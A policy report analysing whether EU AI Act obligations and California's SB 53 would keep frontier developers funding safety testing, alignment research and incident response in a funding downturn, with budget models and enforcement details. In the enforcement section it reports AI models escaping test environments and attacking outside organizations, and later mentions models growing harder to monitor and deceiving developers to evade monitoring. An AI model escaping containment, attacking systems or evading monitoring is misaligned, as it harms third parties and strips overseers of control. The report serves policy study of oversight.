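# Do Legal Safety Mandates Protect AI Safety Work in a Downturn?

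## Safety work, budget cuts and what a legal duty changes

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find, reduce or report the risks of those models. For most of the industry's history, each company decided for itself how much of this work to fund. In 2025 and 2026, the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, began to require the largest developers to do some of it. A mandate, in this report, is a legal duty to do, fund or disclose some safety activity, backed by a penalty. These mandates took effect during a boom, so nobody has yet seen whether they would keep safety work going when money runs short.

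### What safety teams do

A safety function is a team or ongoing activity that an AI developer maintains to address the risks of its models. Safety functions differ widely in how much they cost, and even more in who would notice if they were cut.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For example, testers might give people with little biology training a laboratory-planning task, let half use the model and half use only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. These tests bring in no direct revenue, and a bad result can delay a launch.

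Safeguards in products are easier to justify to a finance department. A typical one is a second, smaller model that screens each request and answer and blocks any about, say, making nerve agents. Business customers want some version of this, if only to avoid bad publicity.

Securing model weights also has commercial value. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, so that a theft would take weeks instead of an hour and someone would probably notice.

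Incident response begins after something has gone wrong. If a monitoring team sees an account using the model to break into hospital networks, the on-call staff close the account, warn the hospitals and work out why the safeguards didn't block the requests.

Risk governance is how a developer decides who may release what, and on what evidence. It includes, for example, having a committee that reads the test results before a launch and can hold the launch back. It also includes maintaining a safety framework, which is the developer's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks.

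Long-horizon alignment research is the safety work least connected to a company's business. Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend, and long-horizon research aims to do this for future, more capable models. It has no product use or legal deadline today. In one kind of experiment, researchers have a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one and measure how much of its full ability the stronger model shows. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems better than they are at the task.

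These activities overlap. A method for reading a model's internal computations may start as long-horizon research and end up inside a product filter, and the same person may work on both in one week. Still, a manager who had to cut costs would see a rough order in which to cut them. Companies would pay for most safeguards, most security and a fair amount of incident response even if no law required them. Funding for testing and governance is less secure, and long-horizon research has the least support outside the research department.

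### The money in late 2026

A downturn is a period in which AI companies' revenue or access to capital falls enough to force cuts in staff, projects or computing power. The industry had not had one by early December 2026. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest in history according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

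The mood was worse than those figures. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell more than 5% by midday, after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on new data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes an analyst who still expected the big technology companies to invest over $1 trillion in 2027, with much slower growth after that. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes "a broad downturn for the AI industry", though its evidence is mostly falling share prices. Falling share prices do not by themselves force anyone to close a team, but they may if investors stop providing new money. Landymore relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was already struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, after first hoping for $30 billion.

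OpenAI, however, was spending at boom-time levels rather than cutting back. It was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That spending leaves the company dependent on outside money, so cuts could come quickly if investors lost patience.

OpenAI has already given a hint of how it might choose among projects. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) cites press reports that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, flat for two months and about 20% below its internal target. In a memo, the company's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly asked staff to consider the direct revenue impact of any project before taking it on, and suggested a horizon of around six months for most projects. He does not single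 out safety teams in the reported passages. But long-horizon alignment research would fail both tests almost by definition, and Brockman proposed them while spending was still rising.

### The budget choice as an inequality

Suppose that a company has to make cuts, and that its managers look only at money. They will keep a safety function if

V + p × S > C

C is what the function costs in a year. V is its commercial value over the same year, from the sales it makes possible and the thefts and scandals it prevents. S is the sanction for dropping work that the law requires, and p is how much the cut raises the chance that a regulator catches the company and imposes that sanction. p × S is therefore the expected penalty that the company avoids by keeping the function. If no outsider would notice a team's absence, its p is close to zero, however large the fine in the statute.

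A hypothetical company has three safety teams, and the law requires only the second. The penalty for not having that team is $100 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Team | Cost | Commercial value | Outcome if p is 10% | Outcome if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safeguards | 20 | 30 | Kept (30 > 20) | Kept (30 > 20) |
| Dangerous-capability tests (legal duty) | 10 | 3 | Kept (3 + 10 > 10) | Cut (3 + 5 < 10) |
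| Long-horizon alignment research | 10 | 4 | Cut (4 < 10) | Cut (4 < 10) |

The safeguards team pays for itself, so the company keeps it with or without a mandate. The alignment team does not cover its cost and no mandate applies to it, so enforcement does not affect whether it survives. (In good years the company may well have funded it anyway, out of conviction or because it helped with recruiting.) Only the testing team depends on enforcement. The managers keep it as long as the chance of detection stays above 7%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the $7 million that the team costs beyond its commercial value. If the regulator loses half its inspectors and the chance of detection drops from 10% to 5%, the managers close the team even though the law still requires it.

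This can happen even if enforcement does not weaken. In a downturn every dollar is harder to replace, because the company can no longer borrow it cheaply or raise it from investors. The inequality can account for this by multiplying C by a factor greater than one. At a factor of 1.4, the testing team's $10 million cost counts as $14 million, while the left-hand side is still $13 million, so the company cuts the team. Other terms may shift too. Commercial value tends to fall with sales, and a fine set as a share of revenue falls with revenue. A company close to bankruptcy also cannot lose more than it has, however large the fine. The savings on salaries start within months, while a fine may take years.

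The example overstates the mandate's protection because it assumes a company either keeps or cuts a whole team. Suppose $6 million of the testing budget pays for tests whose results a regulator would ask to see, and the other $4 million pays for slower follow-up work, such as investigating odd results and building harder tests for the next model. If the follow-up work has a commercial value of $1 million and no inspector would notice its absence, the company gains by cutting it, even at a detection rate of 10%. The team still exists, but with 60% of its budget, and it does only compliance-shaped work, meaning safety work whose form and amount depend on what a regulator can check.

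The bare inequality probably predicts too many cuts, because it leaves out considerations that would add to its left-hand side. Many companies obey the law routinely, without working out the odds, and some of the people who run AI developers care about safety for its own sake. The sanction may also go well beyond a fine, since an order to withdraw a model from a large market, a lawsuit or the loss of a government contract could cost a developer far more. The inequality is more reliable for predicting the direction of a change in protection. Other things being equal, a mandate protects a team less when detection becomes less likely or money gets tighter, and it gives no direct protection to work that it does not cover.

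### Four kinds of duty

A mandate can require a company to disclose something, follow a process, provide staff or money, or achieve a result, and these duties affect a budget in quite different ways.

A duty to disclose requires the company to tell the regulator or the public things such as how it tests its models, what it found and which incidents occurred. The work this directly protects is cheap, since it takes only a few people to write and check the documents. If the invented company halves its testing team, it doesn't breach the duty as long as its next report describes the smaller program truthfully. The rest of the protection comes from the risk of embarrassment. Customers, journalists and rivals can read the report, so a thin program has a commercial cost that it wouldn't have if it were secret. That cost may be smaller in a downturn, when rivals are likely to be cutting as well.

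A duty to follow a process requires the company to carry out certain steps, such as testing each new model before release or putting the results before a committee. Skipping a step is risky because the steps leave records that a regulator can ask for. Doing a step badly is much less risky, because an outsider would need expertise to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The budget will therefore tend to fall toward the cheapest version that still leaves a respectable record, which in the example was $6 million. The protected amount also changes with the business. If the duty applies to each new model, a company that releases two models a year instead of six has to run a third as many rounds of tests.

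A law can also regulate inputs directly by requiring a qualified safety officer, a minimum number of staff or a fixed share of the research budget. Only this kind of duty is set in the same units as the budget. An inspector can check it against the payroll, so p is high, and the finance department knows exactly how far it can cut. The obvious weakness is that a company can relabel engineers who make the product more reliable as safety staff. A minimum set as a percentage also falls with the total, so 5% of a halved research budget is half the money. The duty also doesn't ensure that safety staff have the compute or the authority to find anything out.

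A duty to achieve a result leaves the method to the company. The law might require that nobody steal the weights, or that no model go on sale if its risk exceeds some level. In principle this kind of duty protects the most safety work, because it covers whatever the result requires. That could include research that no statute mentions, if the company has no other way to meet the standard. The difficulty is again with p. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions every day, but severe AI accidents are rare, and a company that makes deep cuts to its safety teams will most likely see nothing happen for a while. By the time an accident happens, the managers who made the cuts may have moved on, and the damage may be larger than anything the company could pay for.

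Real laws mix these duties, sometimes within one article, so the degree of protection varies from clause to clause. Most of these duties seem unlikely to protect long-horizon alignment research. A company can meet a disclosure duty by reporting that it does no such research, and a procedural duty is a poor fit because the research is hard to write down as a series of steps. A minimum level of staff or funding would help if the law defined safety work tightly enough to exclude product engineers. A duty to achieve a result would help if a regulator could tell when the company had failed.

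### Evidence in the absence of a downturn

The AI industry has not yet gone through a downturn under these laws, so all the evidence is indirect and comes in three kinds.

The texts of the laws are the most solid source. They set out which functions a developer must maintain however little money it has, and the sanction for stopping, which is S in the inequality. They are a poor guide to p, which depends on the regulator's staff, its access to the companies and current politics.

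Developers have also reorganized and closed safety teams for reasons other than a shortage of money, such as a change of strategy or the departure of a team's leaders. OpenAI's record matters most here because some of its reorganizations took place while the new laws applied. If a company drops a function during a boom with a mandate in force, the same mandate probably wouldn't save that function in a downturn. But a function's survival during a boom is only weak evidence that the mandate would protect it in a downturn.

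The third kind of evidence comes from older industries. Social media companies, banks, factories and drug makers have all had to do safety work by law while under pressure to save money, and in some cases researchers have measured what happened to that work or to the people it was meant to protect. This is the only evidence that combines a legal duty with real pressure to cut costs, but it is also the furthest from AI. A factory inspector can see at once whether a saw has a guard, while no regulator has a comparable standard for an alignment research program.

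## The EU code of practice: what it makes developers fund, and how it is enforced

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a written standard for AI safety work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that bears on safety budgets. It covers only models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the chapter and assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

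### Article 55 and the Code

The underlying duties come from Article 55 of the Act. A company that offers a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks in the EU, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Article 55 does not mention teams, budgets or research programs.

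The chapter spells these duties out in ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with Article 55, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code alone. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures has therefore not automatically broken the law, although it would have to explain how it met Article 55 without that measure.

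Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but the Code's specific promises, such as six-monthly reports, do not bind it as written. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has to judge Meta's methods on their merits. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters "another way". So in practice, the Office probably judges Meta against the Code too.

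Meta's refusal to sign may matter more as a precedent. A signatory that found the Code too expensive could leave it and make its own case to the Commission that it complies with Article 55. Leaving might not save much at first, since the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. But the minimum that Article 55 requires would then be open to dispute, and a company short of money would have a reason to argue that it requires little.

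### Who is responsible, and with what resources

Commitment 8 comes closest to prescribing how a company is organized and whom it pays. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must assign four responsibilities. Someone, typically a board committee, oversees the whole process of managing systemic risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks, because their work creates them. Someone else supports and monitors those executives and carries out risk assessments. Finally, someone in a role like an internal auditor's tells the board whether the process works.

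The important job for budgets is support and monitoring. The Code presumes that a company has met Measure 8.1 if it takes the steps the Code lists. One step is to give this job to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework, who does not also run research, product development or any other business that might create the risk. When managers decide on cuts, this executive can argue for the testing team without a product budget to defend.

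The separate executive is part of a safe harbor rather than a flat requirement, so a company may divide the responsibilities differently and argue that its arrangement is good enough. The measure also protects only the post, not the staff below it, so a company could cut a chief risk officer's staff from 40 to four and still meet this part of the measure. It can also merge or dissolve safety teams, as OpenAI has done, as long as somebody still holds each responsibility.

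Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. Those resources must include staff, money, computing power and access to information. The measure lists these inputs but sets no amount for any of them. They have to be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks. An inspector therefore could not judge compliance from the payroll alone. They would have to work out how many people the risk calls for, and there is no accepted formula for that.

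The wording does have one advantage in a downturn, because it ties resources to risk and not to revenue. A developer that loses a third of its sales but goes on offering the same models owes the same effort as before. (The Code gives small and mid-sized companies some easier routes, but the largest developers are far too big to use them.)

The glossary's definition of best practice could have the opposite effect. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best at a given time. If one company cuts its testing, its rivals' work still provides a benchmark, but if they all cut in the same year, accepted practice could decline too. For many tasks, though, the Code requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", meaning at the forefront of research, governance and technology, which might also cover some research. This requirement should hold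 up better in a recession because methods that have already been published remain available. However, it governs the quality of the methods and only indirectly the number of people applying them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, analyzes the legal text of Commitment 8, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where the Commission saw the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure. It covers Measure 8.2 and a further measure on risk culture in less depth. This emphasis may well be right for a company drawing up an organization chart, but anyone worried about budget cuts surely has a greater need for clarification of Measure 8.2.

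The report also takes into account *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a rule should have practical effect. Under that principle, a company could hardly satisfy Commitment 8 with a risk officer who had too few staff to carry out a risk assessment, but it could still defend a wide range of budgets.

### Testing teams and outside evaluators

The Code is more concrete about testing. Appendix 3.4 describes who should carry out model evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and tends to do. Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable evidence includes a PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used test they designed, or three years' work in the field. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers can't measure a model's knowledge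 of nerve agents, for example, if it refuses to discuss them. The team also needs computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

The team must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. A manager who wanted to finish the tests in a week would have to explain why. The example does not specify the amount of labor, so 20 days of work by five people (100 person-days) or by 15 people (300 person-days) would match it. The Code requires only that staffing, computing and engineering budgets be "adequate", which its glossary does not define.

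These clauses are somewhat easier to enforce because signatories give the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. The report must include test results, random samples of the model's outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the access and other resources that the testing teams received. If a company cut its testing team from 15 people to five between two models, an attentive official could see the difference. In the budget inequality, this raises p, the added chance of a sanction, for testing teams. No comparable requirement would reveal a cut to long-horizon alignment research.

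Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially independent of the developer, which must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. A developer can't easily cut this work in secret, because the evaluators would notice, and their reports go into the Model Report where confidentiality allows. Models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones are exempt. A developer is also exempt if it searches early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Developers might use this second exemption more often in a downturn if independent testing groups lost funding and staff.

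The code requires a result as well as tests, because a signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. In principle this could require a great deal of safety work, including research. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. If a model doesn't meet them, the company can add safeguards, limit who may use the model or withdraw it. A company short of cash might restrict a risky feature rather than pay for two years of research into making it safe.

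### What shrinks when progress slows

Much of the work the Code requires follows from launching stronger models. A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still valid.

A company does not have to provide the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed since the last report, if it plans to release a stronger model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

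To claim this status, a company compares the model with a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed a full assessment, with a Model Report in the AI Office's hands. The company must also know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the newer model could cause the harm in question.
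- Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- Nothing else that the company knows about the model gives it reason to expect a material increase in risk.

The company makes this judgment itself, separately for each risk, and must justify it in the Model Report. If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company no longer has to have outside evaluators test for that risk before launch or give them free access to test for it afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the six-monthly updates also stop.

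The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But a developer that stops training new models could lose this duty once an open-weight model overtakes its own. The effect on security budgets may be modest, because stolen weights would still hurt the business and a stronger model in development would remain covered.

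### A year of minor updates

The hypothetical company described earlier spends $10 million a year on its testing team, including $6 million on tests that a regulator would ask to see. Suppose it launches two substantially stronger models in a normal year, and each full assessment costs $3 million, including $1 million for working with outside evaluators.

Then revenue falls, and the company cancels its next big training run. It has just released a model, with a full assessment and a complete Model Report. Over the following year it releases three updates to that model, in March, June and October, which make it faster, extend it to more languages and reduce its bookkeeping errors. Before each release, a few staff members spend $100,000 on quick tests. The scores for biology, hacking and the other relevant abilities barely change, and the company concludes that each update is similarly safe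 for every risk it has identified.

None of the updates then needs outside evaluators, and the company doesn't owe a six-monthly report. Required spending on tests falls 95%, from $6 million to $300,000, and the company still complies with the Code. The quiet year affects other duties quite differently.

| Duty | What triggers it or sets its size | In the year of minor updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | A new model, a material change or a six-monthly update | Not needed unless something else changes |
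| Outside evaluation | A model that is not similarly safe | Not needed |
| Security | Capability compared with open-weight models | Continues until an open-weight model overtakes |
| Monitoring after release | The model being on the market | Continues, without the free access for outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents | Continues |
| Review of the safety framework | At least every 12 months | Continues |
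| Named responsibilities and resources | The risks of the company's models | The posts continue, but the company can argue for fewer staff |

Incident reporting is best protected in a downturn, partly because it has deadlines. A company must make a first report within two days if its model's involvement leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. The company can't meet those deadlines without people who can trace what the model did, so they work somewhat like a minimum staffing requirement. The Code also requires the company to fund this work in proportion to the severity of the incident.

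Events outside the company can also require it to repeat the full assessment. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible grounds include a serious incident with a similar model, even a competitor's, and a major improvement in testing methods. If a university group discovered a much better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, the company might have to test again. But in a downturn that slowed the whole field, such discoveries would probably be less frequent.

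The exemptions avoid wasting money on repeating every test when a model hasn't become more dangerous, and the public may be no worse off that year. The damage would come later, because a testing team with almost no mandatory work is an obvious target for cuts, and the people who leave take their experience with them. The Code obliges a company to have enough testers for the models it offers, but doesn't oblige it to keep them on for models it might build later. When money returned and the company trained a much stronger model, the Code would again require qualified testers and state-of-the-art methods, and the company would have to rebuild the team while hurrying to launch.

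### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as explained by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That changed on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can interview staff during investigations and cut a company off from the EU market, as reported by McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Digital Omnibus, which delays other parts of the Act, does not directly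 affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The staff behind these powers is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the Code's drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 companies, that is about two to seven people per company. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 people across this unit and a second one that handles regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. A report by the organization Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

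The AI Office started quickly. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models, Mätzler writes. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that companies can be fined for refusing to answer. A company that honestly reports a small testing team would not be fined for refusal.

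That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. These incidents led the AI Office to question both companies. It found the documents they volunteered insufficient, so in October it sent them requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

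In November the Commission asked the two companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

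This is fast for a regulator that had held its powers for four months. But much of it was a response to spectacular accidents, and a company that quietly halves its testing team may not cause an accident for years. The questions that have become public are about incidents and practices, not headcounts or budgets.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a company's internal work. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. This matters for safety budgets because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but if the exemption is broad, the Commission might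 be unable to punish a company for neglecting safety work during development.

In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

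Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. In a downturn, a company could therefore keep its testing team but have it stop after the first reassuring result, and the team's report would still be accurate about every test it ran.

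The criticism is fair, but the AI Office does not depend entirely on what management tells it. It can test models itself, outside evaluators see part of the work, and whistleblowers can contact it through a confidential channel. Layoffs might make that channel more useful, because they produce former employees who know what the company stopped doing. It is hard to predict whether those people would come forward, especially if they were looking for work in the same small industry.

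### The fine in the budget inequality

The developer keeps the hypothetical testing team only if the expected penalty for closing it, p × S, exceeds $7 million, which is the team's cost minus its commercial value.

The maximum fine under the AI Act can be much higher than the $100 million penalty in the original example. It depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If we use OpenAI's reported annualized revenue of $50 billion as an approximation, the maximum is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. The table shows how large p would have to be to save the same testing team under different fines.

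| Case | Fine ($ million) | p needed to keep the team |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, turnover of $50 billion | 1,500 | 0.5% |
| Maximum fine after turnover falls by 40% | 900 | 0.8% |
| A fine of 5% of the original maximum | 75 | 9% |
| Maximum fine for a company with turnover below €500 million (treating €15 million as $15 million) | 15 | 47% |

For a very large developer, the maximum fine is so big that even a small chance of it should protect the team. A fall in revenue weakens this protection only slightly, and the maximum drops only after a delay because it depends on the previous year's turnover. An order to take a model off the EU market could cost even more. For a developer with modest sales, the maximum fine is so low that the team survives only if closing the team would make a fine about as likely as not.

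However, the maximum is a poor guide to the fine a company should expect. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, and it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. By early December 2026 it had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic, so there was no record to estimate a typical fine from. If the typical fine were 5% of the maximum, p would have to be about 9%.

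The size of p depends on the kind of cut. A company that closed its testing team and then launched a much stronger model would have no proper results to put in its Model Report, and its chance of getting caught would be high. Trimming the team is less risky, because the Commission would have to show that the remaining staff and computing power were inadequate for the risk, and the Code gives no figure for what is adequate. The company could also bring its own experts to say that they were adequate. Suppose it drops the $4 million of slower follow-up work, which has a commercial value of $1 million, for a net saving of $3 million. With a fine of $75 million, the company would have a financial reason to keep the work only if dropping it raised the chance of a sanction by more than 4 percentage points. An increase that large seems unlikely, because no official would expect to see this work.

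In the year of minor updates, the company drops $5.7 million of testing that the Code no longer requires. Because p is zero for that part of the budget, a higher maximum fine would not restore the spending.

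## California's SB 53: a duty to follow a framework the company writes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It lets each large developer write its own safety rules and then makes it unlawful to break them, whereas the EU's Code gives developers a list of measures and expects them to explain any departure. How much safety work SB 53 protects therefore depends on what the company chose to promise and how easily it can withdraw a promise.

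### What the law requires

The statute, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

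Only large frontier developers need a safety framework, which they must publish, follow and review at least once a year. It must describe their approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using their own models internally. All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades human control.

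The law sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. For example, a company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could probably comply by writing that it consults them when it sees a need.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller developer this is a page of basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large one has to add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. ("Not at all" would be a lawful answer to the last item, unless the framework promised otherwise.)

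A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models every three months. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, so a company that wanted to save staff time could try switching to two summaries a year. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists couldn't see if they became less detailed.

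Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines protect an on-call team less than the EU's do, mainly because few incidents qualify. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may well go for years without a reportable incident.

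### A ceiling of $1 million

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, and only large frontier developers have to pay it. OpenAI, with a reported annualized revenue of $50 billion, takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

The hypothetical company keeps its testing team only if the expected penalty exceeds $7 million a year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation isn't enough to make the company keep the team, even if the Attorney General is certain to win the full amount. The table shows how many violations would be enough if each one drew the maximum penalty.

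| Chance of paying the penalties | Violations needed to save the team |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 10% | 71 |

The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations, which the law doesn't explain. Suppose the framework promises four tests for each new model and the company releases six models without running any of them. That could be six violations or 24. If it's 24, the maximum is $24 million, and the company would keep the team if the chance of paying that exceeds 29%. But few companies would drop every test. One that drops a single test before two releases risks $2 million.

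An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set much larger penalties and made violations much more likely to be detected. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, and a 7% chance of that penalty would have been about enough to save the testing team. SB 1047 also required annual audits by independent assessors, who might have noticed if the testing team was gone.

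A violation would probably cost a developer more than the formal penalty. If a court found that a developer had broken its own safety rules, the developer might lose business customers or have trouble raising money, and for a large company either could matter more than $1 million. But the Attorney General would first have to bring the case, and an AI downturn could make that less likely. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of them in technology, so the state might be cutting its own staff in the same year.

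### Deleting a test before cutting the team

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval. The law doesn't prohibit changes that weaken the framework, and it doesn't set a standard for what counts as a good justification.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that dropped a test to save money would therefore risk breaking the law by claiming it had found a better one. It could safely write that the test cost too much for what it revealed, if its managers believed that.

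Suppose the hypothetical company's framework promises a biology trial before each release, in which novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. Each trial costs $1.5 million, and the company releases two models a year. It wants to replace the trial with an automated set of biology questions that costs $100,000 per model, which would save $2.8 million a year.

The company could dismiss the staff and release both models without the trials. That would break its framework twice, for a maximum penalty of $2 million, plus more if its transparency reports gave the impression that the trials had taken place. If the fines were the only consequence, the company would still save money.

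The lawful way is cheaper still:

- On March 1, the company replaces the trial with the automated questions in its framework.
- On March 30, it publishes the new framework and a justification, which explains that the trials took three months and had never changed a release decision.
- In April, the staff who ran the trials leave.
- In June, it releases a new model with a transparency report that accurately summarizes the answers to the automated questions.

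The company has committed no violation and has used a few days of its lawyers' time. A higher penalty would not bring the trials back, just as it would not bring back the tests that the Code's exemptions remove. It could even do some harm by giving companies a stronger reason to promise little in the first place.

The main safeguard is that the company has to make the change in public. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard where the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. A hostile headline about the deleted trial might cost the company more than $2.8 million, or nothing if rivals were deleting their own trials that spring.

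EU law may be the stronger check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. If OpenAI deleted a test to save money, the AI Office could see the change and ask whether the remaining methods were still state of the art.

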